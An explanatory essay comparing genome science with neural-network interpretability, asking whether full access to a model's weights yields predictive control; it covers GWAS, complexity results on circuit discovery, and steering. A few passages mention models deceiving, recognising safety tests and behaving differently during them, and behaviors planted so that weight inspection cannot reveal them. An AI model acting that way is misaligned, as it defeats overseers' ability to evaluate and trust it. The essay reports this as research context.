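# Whether complete access to an AI model's internals can yield predictive control of its behavior: evidence from genomics and from neural networks

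## What complete access and predictive control mean

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers. An automatic procedure called training adjusts these numbers until the program does its task well. A large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, can contain billions or even trillions of them. Complete access to a system is the ability to read, copy and change every internal part of it. Whoever holds a model has this access to its numbers, and can also record each step of the computation that leads to an answer. Predictive control is a stronger condition. It means being able to say in advance what a given internal change will do, and to get that effect without unwanted others, even in untested situations.

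AI companies have complete access to their own models but still learn about the models' habits from the outside. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how, after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar in tone. Staff checked its verbal tics and found that use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. They later traced the habit to the training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which a scoring rule gave higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", but the habit had also spread to responses without it. Although OpenAI had all the model's weights throughout, staff found the cause by comparing outputs and training scores. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it developed the same habit.

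Biologists faced a similar gap earlier. The Human Genome Project, an international public effort that ran from 1990 to 2003, sequenced nearly all human DNA, and its leaders expected this to bring new power over disease. It brought some of that power, but no general ability to adjust human traits, most of which turned out to depend on thousands of small causes. People disagree about how well this history applies to neural networks, but optimists use the comparison too. Eric Ho, chief executive of Goodfire, which builds tools for inspecting and editing networks, said in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* that his team thinks about the analogy "a lot".

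### The parts of a genome and of a network

A genome is all of an organism's DNA, which in humans is about 3 billion chemical letters long. Genes are the stretches that a cell copies into a messenger molecule and then uses as instructions for building a protein. Humans have around 20,000 genes, which make up barely 2% of the genome, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome’s Tangled Physicality May Confound AI*. Some of the rest, and perhaps much of it, helps regulate genes by switching them on and off in different cells at different times.

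Any two people's DNA sequences are 99.9% identical, but in a sequence of 3 billion letters that leaves about 3 million differences. The places where people differ are called variants. A trait is any characteristic that varies between people, such as height, blood pressure or the presence of a disease. Around the time of the genome's first draft, Francis Collins, who led the public genome project, explained with McKusick and Jegalian in *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science* that cystic fibrosis, sickle cell anemia and Huntington disease each come from changes in a single gene and run in families according to simple rules. Diabetes, heart disease and the major mental illnesses also run in families, but they don't follow simple rules, and diet and surroundings contribute to them.

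A neural network's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how strongly each unit, or neuron, influences the next. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to make the correct next word in a snippet of text slightly more likely. For a language model, this happens trillions of times. Activations are the numbers the trained network computes while processing a particular input, one for each neuron. Because the weights stay the same across prompts, they correspond to the genome in the comparison with biology, and behaviors correspond to traits.

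Single neurons are poor units of study because most of them respond to many unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activation across many neurons, or directions in activation space, that each appear to stand for one concept. They usually find them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct the activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary.

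Researchers can also change a model's internals. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares editing the weights to extremely precise brain surgery, and describes how researchers copy activations from one prompt into the model's processing of another to find where it stores a fact. The results are often messy. Even when there is strong evidence that a concept is in one part of a model, editing another part can sometimes change that concept.

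### Four things that "understanding" can mean

People say they understand a genome or a network when they have done any of several different things, and success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

The most basic task is to describe the parts. After sequencing the genome, biologists turned to the locations of genes and the chemical patterns that determine whether a gene is on or off in a given tissue. *Has the revolution arrived?* (Collins, 2010) calls these the genome's "parts list". The equivalent for neural networks is a catalogue of features. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, reported that its researchers had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. He added that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more.

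A second achievement is explaining one output after the fact. A doctor can say why a particular child has cystic fibrosis by pointing to the child's copies of one gene. For neural networks, Amodei gives the example of the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Researchers traced how the feature for Dallas activates a feature for Texas, which together with "capital" then activates Austin. This explains one answer but gives little help with the next question, unless the same steps operate there too.

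Prediction on untested cases is harder. In machine learning, a "prediction" is whatever a model outputs. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, contrast this with the scientific sense, a testable expectation about what will happen under stated conditions. The scientific sense is the one that matters for control. Genetics allows such predictions in some cases. Collins wrote that by 2010 doctors could accurately predict patients' responses to more than a dozen drugs from their genes.

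In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small neural networks to accept or reject strings of parentheses. The training strings fitted two rules equally well. One rule accepts any string with as many closing as opening parentheses, and the other also requires the parentheses to nest properly. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training, so testing on such strings could not reveal which rule it had learned. The string ")(" distinguishes the rules because it has equal counts but bad nesting. Before looking at any strings of that sort, the researchers examined the networks' attention, the numbers that set how much a network draws on each earlier position in its input. In some networks, the attention pattern marked the exact positions where nesting broke down, and those networks usually applied the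 nesting rule to the new strings.

In the same experiment, the pattern reliably predicted the nesting rule but did not cause it. When the researchers switched off the components with the pattern, they found that some had been working against the rule. Li and colleagues point out that geneticists also rely on signs that aren't causes, as when they link red hair with tolerance to painkillers. The models in the experiment were tiny, though, and the researchers knew the main candidate rules beforehand, which nobody does for a commercial chatbot.

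The last achievement is to change one behavior without affecting the rest. A good example from medicine is the drug STI-571, now better known as imatinib. Chronic myelogenous leukemia arises when parts of chromosomes 9 and 22 fuse and the cell begins to make an abnormal protein. Chemists designed the drug to block that protein, and Collins and colleagues reported dramatic results in early trials on patients with advanced disease. The target was unusually favorable because the abnormal protein was the central cause of the illness and cells without the fusion do not make it. In Anthropic's best-known edit to a network, by contrast, researchers amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude, and the model brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations. The feature had a strong and recognizable effect, but the researchers had not found a way to confine it.

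### The promises of 2000 and 2025

On June 26, 2000, President Bill Clinton announced the first survey of the human genome at the White House, with Britain's prime minister, Tony Blair, joining by satellite. The public project had so far mapped 97% of the genome and sequenced 85%. In the White House's *Remarks by the President, Prime Minister Tony Blair of England (via Satellite)* (2000), Clinton said that genome science would "revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases", and that doctors would increasingly cure Alzheimer's, diabetes and cancer "by attacking their genetic roots". Blair ranked the achievement above the discovery of antibiotics, and Francis Collins spoke of a first glimpse of "our own instruction book".

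Craig Venter, whose company Celera had sequenced the genome in competition with the public project, said there was at least the potential to reduce cancer deaths "to zero during our lifetimes". According to the White House transcript, he also described human physiology in the same speech as the product of "complex and seemingly infinite interactions amongst all our genes and the environment". So the speakers knew about the complexity but expected medicine to overcome it.

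Collins and his co-authors also forecast that predictive genetic tests would probably be available for many common conditions by 2010, and that gene-based "designer drugs" for diabetes, high blood pressure and mental illness would be reaching the market by 2020. Their confidence reflected how few genes researchers expected to find; for diabetes, the estimate was "five to ten - and perhaps more." Later scans found hundreds of relevant positions in the genome. According to one proposal, the omnigenic model, nearly every gene active in the relevant cells has some influence on a disease of this kind.

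Ten years on, Collins reviewed his own record in the journal *Nature*. He reprinted six predictions for 2010 from an old slide:

- predictive tests for a dozen conditions
- interventions to reduce risk for several of them
- many primary-care providers beginning to practise genetic medicine
- wide availability of genetic testing of embryos, with fierce debate over its limits
- a ban on genetic discrimination in the United States
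- unequal access to genetic medicine

Collins judged that all six predictions had come true, "with some caveats". That is fair, but none of them set a standard of accuracy, and a test can be on sale even if it predicts very little. In the same article, Collins acknowledged that the consequences for clinical medicine had been "modest". Genome-wide association studies, which scan many people's DNA for variants that are more common with a given disease, had accounted for only a small fraction of the inherited differences in risk, so the ability to make meaningful predictions was "still quite limited". He could also point to successes, including imatinib and several other cancer drugs, and tests that showed which breast cancer patients needed chemotherapy.

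Other assessments were harsher. *Human genome at ten* (Butler) reported a *Nature* poll of more than 1,000 life scientists, most of whom did not expect the revolution against disease for decades. *Precision medicine's rosy predictions haven't come true* (Joyner and Paneth, 2019) reviewed a lecture Collins gave in 1999 and concluded that its forecasts had failed. But twenty years after the draft sequences, the trade magazine GEN called Collins's longer list of forecasts "fairly accurate overall".

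The disagreement shrinks when forecasts about reading DNA are separated from forecasts about using it. Access to the genome came sooner than Collins forecast, but medical uses took longer. He expected the cost of sequencing a person's genome to fall below $1,000 by 2030, and the sequencing company Illumina claimed to have reached that price in 2014. He expected successful gene therapy for a few conditions by 2010, but the two American approvals that GEN counted came in 2017 and 2019. He also expected that by 2020 doctors would check patients' genes before prescribing drugs, but a specialist told GEN that such testing "remains relatively rare".

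Amodei makes the corresponding case for AI in his essay. Because developers cannot see how their models work, he wrote, they "cannot meaningfully predict" harmful behaviors such as deception, and so struggle to rule them out. His remedy is to develop interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, into a highly precise "brain scan". The scan would have a high probability of revealing tendencies to lie or seek power, as well as weaknesses to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. By looking inside a model, developers "might be able to systematically block all jailbreaks" and could set limits on the range of its possible errors. He wrote that he would bet strongly on reaching a reliable scan within five to ten years, and that Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems by 2027.

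Amodei mainly promises diagnosis. In his medical analogy, a scan finds the disease, other training methods treat it, and a second scan checks the result. He also raised an obvious objection: if researchers knew every concept and circuit in a model, "So what?" He answered with an experiment in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams, some using interpretability tools, worked out what it was. Ho wants Goodfire to go further and make "direct surgical interventions" that remove harmful behavior and strengthen good behavior. He is a founder with a product to sell, but his goal, unlike Amodei's, amounts to predictive control.

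### What a menu of controllable traits would have required

Suppose a table has a row for each trait and a column for each part of the system, and each entry gives how much the trait changes when someone changes that part by one unit. The table is a menu for picking traits if every row has only a few large entries, each part affects only one trait, and the entries stay the same across individuals and situations. Nobody at the White House literally promised such a menu for human traits, but attacking a disease at its genetic roots depends on the same conditions, because someone has to find the genetic causes and change them.

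Human gene regulation meets none of these conditions. The genome contains hundreds of thousands of enhancers, perhaps millions. These are pieces of DNA where regulatory proteins gather to switch genes on. Many enhancers may control a single gene, and each enhancer may influence several genes. The same regulatory protein can activate a gene in one type of cell and suppress it in another, depending on which other proteins are present. According to Lee and colleagues, features in neural networks have similar problems. Changing one feature often affects several behaviors, and the same change does not reliably produce the same shift on similar inputs. Several features can also appear to drive one behavior, with no principled way to tell which of them does.

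Control may still be possible when the rows and columns are crowded. If researchers knew every entry, the entries held constant, and the system had many more parts than traits, they could usually use ordinary algebra to find a combination of small changes that moves one trait and cancels out in all the others. In practice, tiny effects are hard to measure, the combination needs many simultaneous changes, and entries that depend on the state of other parts change as soon as anyone acts on them. With complete access to a neural network, a developer can alter a million weights as easily as one, so the number of changes is no longer an obstacle. Complete access also makes tiny effects easier to measure, because experiments on a network are easy to run and repeat, but it does not stop the entries from changing.

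### How to judge the evidence

Claims of success in either field call for the same four checks.

An account of a genome or a network must first be accurate for people or inputs not used to produce it, and preferably for inputs of a different kind. Lee and colleagues rated four common families of interpretability methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and found that none meets all three standards. They rated sparse autoencoders "maybe" on prediction and failed them on reproducibility. These ratings are judgments from a position paper, not measurements, but they show how rarely anyone has tested whether such claims predict new cases.

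Selectivity is the share of a change's effects that were intended. The edit that produced Golden Gate Claude would pass any test of its intended effect but fail any test for side effects. A study of an edited gene or model feature is therefore incomplete if it reports only the intended effect.

*The limited upside of interpretability*, a skeptical essay, argues that the most efficient way to predict what a complex agent will do in an environment is generally to run it there. This objection is stronger for neural networks than for genomes. Seeing how a human genome turns out means waiting for a person to grow up and age, so even a mediocre forecast at birth of heart disease at sixty has some value. Running a network on a prompt takes seconds, so predictions from its internals are useful mainly where running it is impossible or unsafe, or where there are too many possible inputs to try.

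Finally, inspecting the internals has to work better than methods that don't use them. In medicine, the alternative is often to ask about family history. For AI models, the alternatives are test prompts, further training and plain instructions. OpenAI dealt with the goblin habit by removing the faulty scoring rule, filtering the training data and adding an instruction, all without inspecting the model's internals. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer "largely untested", and ask of each method whether the same task could be done as well without it. But comparing methods only on habits that anyone can spot in the output, like the goblins, would understate the value of internals, which have the most to offer when outputs may be misleading. Amodei compares talking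 to a model to check for deception with asking someone whether they are a terrorist, and Barez and colleagues note that a model may recognize a safety test and behave differently during it.

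## What theory says access can and cannot give

Running a copy of a model shows how it will answer one prompt, with or without a change to its internals, but no developer can run every prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts 100 pieces long. Genomes raise the same difficulty, since even a stretch of 100 DNA letters has about 10⁶⁰ possible sequences. *From genotypes to organisms* (Manrubia, Cuesta and colleagues, 2020), a review of how DNA sequences give rise to traits, calls the number of possible sequences "an apparently insurmountable problem".

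What matters, then, is whether knowledge of the internals allows predictions about inputs that nobody has run, at a lower cost than running them.

### Computational irreducibility

Peter S. Park argues in *The limited upside of interpretability* that access to an advanced AI's internals mostly will not give predictive control of its behavior. His argument rests on computational irreducibility, which means that no simplified model can predict a system's future state, so the only way to learn the outcome is to let the system run through every step. The solar system is reducible, since astronomers can calculate the Earth's position millions of years ahead. Park cites ecologists who think ecosystems are often irreducible, because their many interacting parts can create situations that nobody could have listed beforehand. He expects the same of powerful AI systems acting in the world. He also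 blames irreducibility for the failure of the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate a brain from the bottom up.

Park accepts that rough predictions are possible. Nobody can track every molecule in a gas, but its temperature and pressure follow a simple law. He expects coarse models of AI systems to work similarly, though only for a narrow range of questions.

The first commenter under the essay replied that rough predictions may be enough for safety. Nobody can predict the moves of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can expect it to win. Similarly, researchers might discover that a model internally checks whether it is in a test environment, and that its behavior changes greatly when they alter the result of that check. The commenter called this scenario unrealistically optimistic but noted that Park's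 argument doesn't rule it out. Park answered that he was "not completely pessimistic" about coarse information.

The commenter is right that the argument rules out less than it first seems to. Park offers an analogy with ecosystems rather than a proof, and a complicated process can still have a shortcut. A protein folds through an enormous number of small movements, but DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the final shape from the protein's sequence without simulating them. Manrubia and colleagues describe its accuracy as rivaling that of laboratory measurement. The AlphaZero example is an easy case, though, because DeepMind built the program to win, and its past games would support the same forecast without any examination of its internals. It is harder to find out what a language model will pursue in situations where nobody has observed it.

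### Questions that stay hard with every weight in hand

Complexity theory, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, offers proofs. Its standard example is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Checking a proposed setting is quick, but finding one may require trying a large share of the 2ⁿ settings of n variables. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a "yes" can be checked quickly in this way, and P is the class of those that can be solved quickly. SAT is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most theorists believe that no such method exists, which is written P ≠ NP.

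A neural network can encode a SAT problem, which asks whether some assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) shows how to do this with ReLU neurons, a common type that outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A neuron that computes 1 minus its input turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, which is logical "not". A neuron that adds up n inputs and subtracts n − 1 outputs 1 only if every input is 1, which is logical "and". Such neurons can be quickly combined into a network equivalent to any given formula. Some input makes that network output 1 exactly when the formula has a solution, so deciding whether such an input exists is as hard as solving SAT, even for someone who can read all the weights.

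Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of networks is NP-complete, but they also wrote a program that can verify properties of some real networks. Each ReLU neuron is either active or inactive. Once the state of every neuron is fixed, the network is linear and easy to analyze, but 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 10⁹⁰. To avoid checking them all, the program temporarily allows values that violate the ReLU rule and repairs the violations one at a time. It considers a neuron's active and inactive cases separately only when the repairs are not enough. Katz and colleagues ran it on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLU neurons. Among other results, they proved that the networks will always report no conflict if the other aircraft is far enough away.

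This predicts with certainty how the networks behave on inputs that nobody ran. But the networks were tiny compared with language models, and the property was easy to state in terms of the inputs, which were numbers such as the speeds and courses of the two aircraft. Nobody knows how to state "never deceives the user" in terms of a language model's inputs.

Barceló and colleagues studied how hard it is to answer questions about a single decision by a yes-or-no classifier. One question is how few input features would have to change to reverse the decision. This is quick to answer for linear models and decision trees, but NP-complete for neural networks. Another is which smallest set of features guarantees the decision regardless of the rest of the input. For neural networks, this would probably stay hard even if every NP problem could be solved instantly.

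Barceló and colleagues also considered how many inputs a network accepts when some features are fixed. Running the network on 10,000 random inputs with those features fixed estimates the share it accepts to within about one percentage point, which is often good enough. But a sample of that size will almost never distinguish behavior that occurs on one input in a trillion from behavior that never occurs. The researchers proved that, under standard assumptions, no fast method can estimate the count for every network to within a small percentage of its true value, which rare cases would require. A fast method does exist for linear models.

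*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyzes how hard it is to find circuits, the sets of connected neurons that carry out a computation. One problem is to find a circuit below a given size that reproduces a network's output without the other neurons. This problem is NP-complete if the circuit only has to work on one known input. If it has to work on every possible input, the problem is in a class that theorists believe to be harder still. The search remains hard in shallow networks, and approximate versions are no easier.

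Adolfi and colleagues found similar difficulty in problems closer to control. Finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output is NP-complete, even for a single input. Activation patching copies neurons' activations from one input into the model's runs on other inputs. Finding a small set of neurons for which this produces the first input's output on a list of others is also NP-complete.

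Some more modest tasks can be done quickly. One is to find all neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another. Another is to find what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron known to be indispensable to it. A simple method is to remove neurons one by one until the output changes. The circuit just before the change still works, and the last neuron removed is the indispensable one. Many of the circuit's other neurons may be superfluous.

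Popular circuit-finding programs also delete one component at a time, and Adolfi and colleagues think this explains their mixed record. These programs are well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits for the inputs they use, but they aren't guaranteed to find the smallest circuit or one that stays accurate on other inputs. A researcher who tests a circuit only on familiar inputs may not notice either problem.

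### What the hardness results leave open

If P ≠ NP, no method can solve an NP-complete problem quickly in every case, but that is weak evidence about any particular trained network. The proofs use networks built to encode a puzzle, and ordinary training may never produce anything like them. Engineers routinely solve large SAT problems because the formulas that come up in practice are often much easier than the worst ones. The collision-avoidance networks were also easier than the worst case the theory allows. Barceló and colleagues list their focus on the worst case as one of the limits of their work.

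Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but say that the evidence so far "speaks against this". They point out that existing methods give conflicting results and often find circuits that do not match the model's behavior. This is fairly weak support, because a poor method can also fail on an easy problem. The worst case becomes more relevant when someone wants to hide a behavior. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that someone can plant in certain networks behaviors that no efficient inspection of the weights will reveal.

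All these results also depend on unproved assumptions, and in October 2026 a well-known one turned out to be false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that any method for 3-SAT, a restricted form of SAT, needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is some fixed positive number. OpenAI refuted it with a faster algorithm. The results on networks do not rest on that hypothesis:

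| Result | What it assumes | Status of the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues: verifying a property of a network is hard | P ≠ NP | Open |
| Barceló and colleagues: explaining a network's decision is hard | P ≠ NP | Open |
| Barceló and colleagues: deeper networks are harder to explain than shallow ones | A certain series of complexity classes (the W(Maj) hierarchy) never collapses | Open |
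| Adolfi and colleagues: finding small circuits is hard | P ≠ NP | Open |
| Adolfi and colleagues: it stays hard when the circuit is small or the network shallow | FPT ≠ W[1] | Open, but with less support than before |

The assumption in the last row is that some problems remain hard even when the thing sought is small, such as finding k people in a large crowd who all know each other, when k is small. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implied this assumption, so refuting the hypothesis removed an argument for the assumption. The refutation does not make the assumption false, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow stressed about all such consequences of the hypothesis in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity.

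Fortnow added that the new algorithm does not help with NP problems in general, because translating them into 3-SAT can add too many variables. It has no practical use for 3-SAT either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm tries every possibility on any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer could store. A proof that P = NP, by contrast, could undermine most of the table. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow wrote that P versus NP was still unsolved and that he expected a solution to need techniques that AI will not find on its own.

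### How small causes can add up to control

The circuit problems are hard partly because solving them means finding a small, exact set of parts. Changing a behavior does not always require such a set. If thousands of small causes add together, a modest number of deliberate changes can change the total a lot.

In a simple model, a trait depends on N positions in the DNA. Each person has two copies of the DNA at each position, each copy has a one-half chance of being the favorable version, and each favorable copy raises the trait by b. A person has zero, one or two favorable copies at a given position with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so each position adds b²/2 to the trait's variance if the positions are independent. The total variance is then Nb²/2, and the standard deviation is b√(N/2).

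Switching one position from no favorable copies to two raises the trait by 2b. The number of switches needed to move it by one standard deviation is therefore b√(N/2) divided by 2b, which is √(N/8). For 10,000 variants this comes to about 35. An average person has no favorable copies at around 2,500 of the positions, so there are plenty to choose from. (The sum counts only genetic differences. If people's surroundings contribute the same amount of variance again, it takes 50 switches.)

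Each variant in this example explains one ten-thousandth of the genetic variation, so knowing any one of them barely helps predict the trait. Yet changing 35 of them would move someone from the average to roughly the top sixth of the population, because deliberate changes all go in the same direction and their effects add up. In the natural differences between people, favorable and unfavorable copies mostly cancel out, so those differences grow only with the square root of the number of variants.

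A similar calculation applies to networks. The activations of n neurons can be treated as a point in n-dimensional space. Suppose the score for some behavior, such as how formal an answer is, depends on how far this point lies along one line, the readout direction. Pushing the activations a distance L at an angle θ from the readout direction then changes the score by L cos θ, so a push aligned with that direction raises it by L.

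For a push in a random direction, the angle is usually close to 90 degrees. The squared cosines of the angles between the push and n perpendicular axes add up to 1, so their average is 1/n and a typical cosine is about 1/√n. An aligned push is therefore about √n times as effective as a typical random push of the same length. In several medium-sized language models, a layer's activations form a list of 4,096 numbers, so the factor is 64.

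Changing a single neuron may do no better than a random push. If the readout direction weights all 4,096 neurons equally, moving one of them by L changes the score by L/64. The aligned push moves every neuron by L/64 and changes the score by the full L. So a behavior spread evenly over a layer can respond strongly to a coordinated change even though no single neuron has much effect. Adding such a vector to a running model is called steering, and its measured results vary.

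AI developers can use a single backward pass through the network, the same procedure they use in training, to calculate how a slight change to each neuron would affect the output for one input. Geneticists have to estimate the corresponding effects from data on large groups of people.

### What breaks the sums

Both calculations assume that effects add, which fails if the parts interact. Thirty-five switched variants form 595 pairs. Suppose each pair has an extra effect 6% as large as the effect of one switch. If all these extra effects push the trait down, they cancel the whole gain. If their directions are random, they mostly offset each other, and the result is off by only about 4%. The error therefore depends on whether the interactions have a consistent direction as well as on how large they are. Geneticists have measured this in yeast and found that most of the genetic variation in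 traits is additive.

Effects that add up within the normal range may not do so beyond it. If the effects kept adding up, a person with every favorable copy in the example would be 141 standard deviations above average. For height, with a standard deviation of about 6 centimeters, that would be more than 8 meters above average. The effects would stop adding up long before then. The calculation for a network has the same limit, because later layers may respond in proportion to a small change but quite differently to a large one.

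The next problem is pleiotropy, because the same changes also affect other traits. Suppose that the 35 switches have equally large effects on a second trait with the same spread, but in random directions. Most of these effects cancel, so the second trait typically moves by about a sixth of a standard deviation. That might be tolerable for one trait, but among a thousand such traits, two or three would be expected to move by half a standard deviation or more. If the variants that raise the first trait all raise the second too, the effects don't cancel and both traits move by the same amount. Superposition would create the same problem in networks, because the directions for overlapping concepts cannot all be perpendicular, and a push along one shifts some of the others.

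Finally, control requires knowing the effects of each change. If a geneticist picks the right version of each variant only 75% of the time, half the gain is lost, because the quarter of switches that are wrong cancel another quarter that are right. At 50% accuracy there is no gain on average. In a network, a push along an estimated direction that is 60 degrees off also keeps half its intended effect, which is 32 times the effect of a typical random push. But the part of the push at right angles to the readout direction is about 87% as long as the whole push, and it may change behaviors that nobody was measuring.

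### Sloppy models

Researchers can also predict a system well without knowing most of its parts precisely. For example, the amount of a protein in a cell settles at the rate of production divided by the rate of breakdown. If biologists measure only the settled amount, they learn the ratio of the two rates but neither rate itself, because doubling both leaves that amount unchanged. They can still predict that doubling production alone will double the amount.

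Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues found this pattern on a much larger scale in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (2007). They calculated how sensitive the behavior of 17 published models of processes inside cells was to changes in the models' parameters, the numbers that stand for reaction rates and similar quantities. In every model, a few combinations of parameters mattered a great deal and many others hardly mattered. They call such models "sloppy". The sensitivities were spread over many factors of ten. A combination with a sensitivity a million times smaller than another's can vary a thousand times as much before the model's behavior changes by the same amount.

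In one of their examples, a model of how cells respond to growth factors, fitting all 48 parameters together to experimental data gave precise predictions but left the individual parameters very uncertain. Measuring the parameters one by one worked less well for prediction. The measurements had to be extremely precise and nearly complete, because even one badly known parameter could belong to a combination that affected the predictions. This is an argument against assuming that a better parts list will bring better forecasts in biology. Manrubia and colleagues describe a related pattern in simple models of RNA and proteins, where huge numbers of different sequences fold into the same shape, so it is often possible to predict the shape without knowing the exact sequence.

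Every parameter of a neural network is known exactly, but sloppiness still affects how much of that detail a person would need. If only a few combinations of weights determine a behavior, a description far shorter than the full list of weights could predict it. The protein example suggests that a description that predicts a system's behavior under familiar conditions can still omit what determines its response to a new intervention. If a drug shuts off production, the time the protein takes to disappear depends only on the breakdown rate, which the earlier measurements did not reveal.

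## Statistical maps from genomes to traits

To estimate what a variant does, geneticists compare people who carry it with people who do not. At first they could afford to test only a few variants at a time, so they started with genes they already suspected of affecting a trait, and much of what they reported turned out to be wrong.

### Guessing the genes in advance

Many antidepressants act on serotonin, a chemical that nerve cells use to signal to each other. Researchers therefore suspected that a gene that helps those cells reabsorb serotonin might influence depression. Early studies linked a variant in this gene to the disorder, but other groups often failed to repeat the result. In a 2003 paper, researchers explained the inconsistency by proposing that the variant raised the risk mainly in people who had lived through stressful events. By 2018 other scientists had cited that paper more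 than 8,000 times.

Richard Border, Matthew Keller and colleagues tested this line of work in *No support for historical candidate gene* (2019). They took the 18 genes most studied in connection with depression, registered their analysis plan in advance, and used datasets of 62,000 to 443,000 people. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly linked with depression than other genes were, and the researchers found no sign that stress changed the effects of the best-known variants. The data were good enough to show real effects, since childhood trauma was associated with 66% higher odds of a depression diagnosis. Poor measurement was also unlikely to explain the lack of genetic findings. In simulations, the researchers assigned half of the diagnoses and half of the trauma reports at random, and samples like theirs still revealed effects of the size that a study of 1,000 people might find.

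The earlier studies were too small. Border and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies of how candidate genes interact with the environment, in which the median study had 345 participants. Novel studies reported positive results 96% of the time, but attempts to repeat them succeeded only 27% of the time. The strongest variant in a later scan of 480,000 people raised the odds of depression by 4.4%, and detecting it reliably takes about 34,000 people, even if researchers test no other variant. Depression is still heritable, but through "many many variants" with tiny effects, as Keller stressed in the University of Colorado Boulder's *Do depression genes exist* (2019).

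### How a genome-wide association study works

A genome-wide association study (GWAS) avoids the guesswork by testing variants across the whole genome. *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues, 2022) pooled 281 such studies with 5.4 million participants. It used about 1.4 million single-nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), which are positions where people commonly differ by a single DNA letter. Each person has zero, one or two copies of a given letter at each position.

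For each SNP in turn, the researchers fit a line:

height = a + b × (number of copies) + adjustments for things like age, sex and ancestry

The slope b is the estimated effect of one copy. For a disease, geneticists compare how common the letter is among patients and among healthy people. With 1.4 million tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 69,000 hits, so they use a threshold of 5 in 100 million. They then discard hits that only repeat the signal of a neighbor, which left Yengo and colleagues with 12,111 SNPs. As a check, the team estimated the effects again in 49,160 Estonians, and the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.93.

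Samples have to be so large because the threshold is strict. For a variant to have an even chance of passing, the number of people multiplied by the share of variation the variant explains must be about 30. *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average common variant that passed a similar test explained 0.023% of the variation in its trait. An even chance of finding such a variant requires about 130,000 people. The explained share depends on the square of the effect, so a variant with a tenth of that effect would require 13 million.

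Ancestry can produce false hits. Dutch people are taller on average than Italians, so in a sample that mixes the two, any variant that is more common in the Netherlands will be correlated with greater height, whether or not it affects growth. Statistical adjustments for broad ancestry remove most of this problem but not always all of it. Wainschtein and colleagues found that their heritability estimates for schooling and for a test of reasoning were too high until they also adjusted for where in Britain people were born.

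Even a true hit doesn't show which variant affects the trait, which gene it acts on, or in which cells. People inherit DNA in blocks, typically 10,000 to 100,000 letters long, so a variant that affects height makes its neighbors appear to affect it too. *An expanded view of complex traits* (Boyle, Li and Pritchard, 2017) estimated that 62% of common SNPs are associated with height but that only about 4% of SNPs affect it. Unlike most people who work with correlations, geneticists can rule out reverse causation, because a disease cannot change the DNA a person was born with. Statistical fine-mapping can narrow down which variant matters, but *A practical view of fine-mapping and gene prioritization* warns that laboratory tests may not be able to pick up effects as small as those GWAS now detect.

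### The missing heritability

Heritability is the share of a trait's variation within a population that is associated with genetic differences. Researchers traditionally estimated it by comparing relatives, for example by measuring how much more alike identical twins are than other siblings. Twin studies give an estimate of about 80% for height.

The first GWAS fell far short of such figures. In 2009 Manolio and colleagues drew attention to this gap, which became known as missing heritability. Liu, Li and Pritchard (2019), in *Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance*, note that the 18 positions then linked to type 2 diabetes accounted for 6% of its expected heritability. *Using Extended Genealogy to Estimate Components of Heritability* lists possible explanations: many common variants with weak effects, rare variants that the tests of the time missed, interactions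 between genes, and estimates from relatives that were too high.

For height, the explained share grew slowly as samples expanded. *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data*, *Forensic skeletal and molecular anthropology face to face* and *Genes and genomes and unnecessary complexity in precision medicine* report several of the earlier scans:

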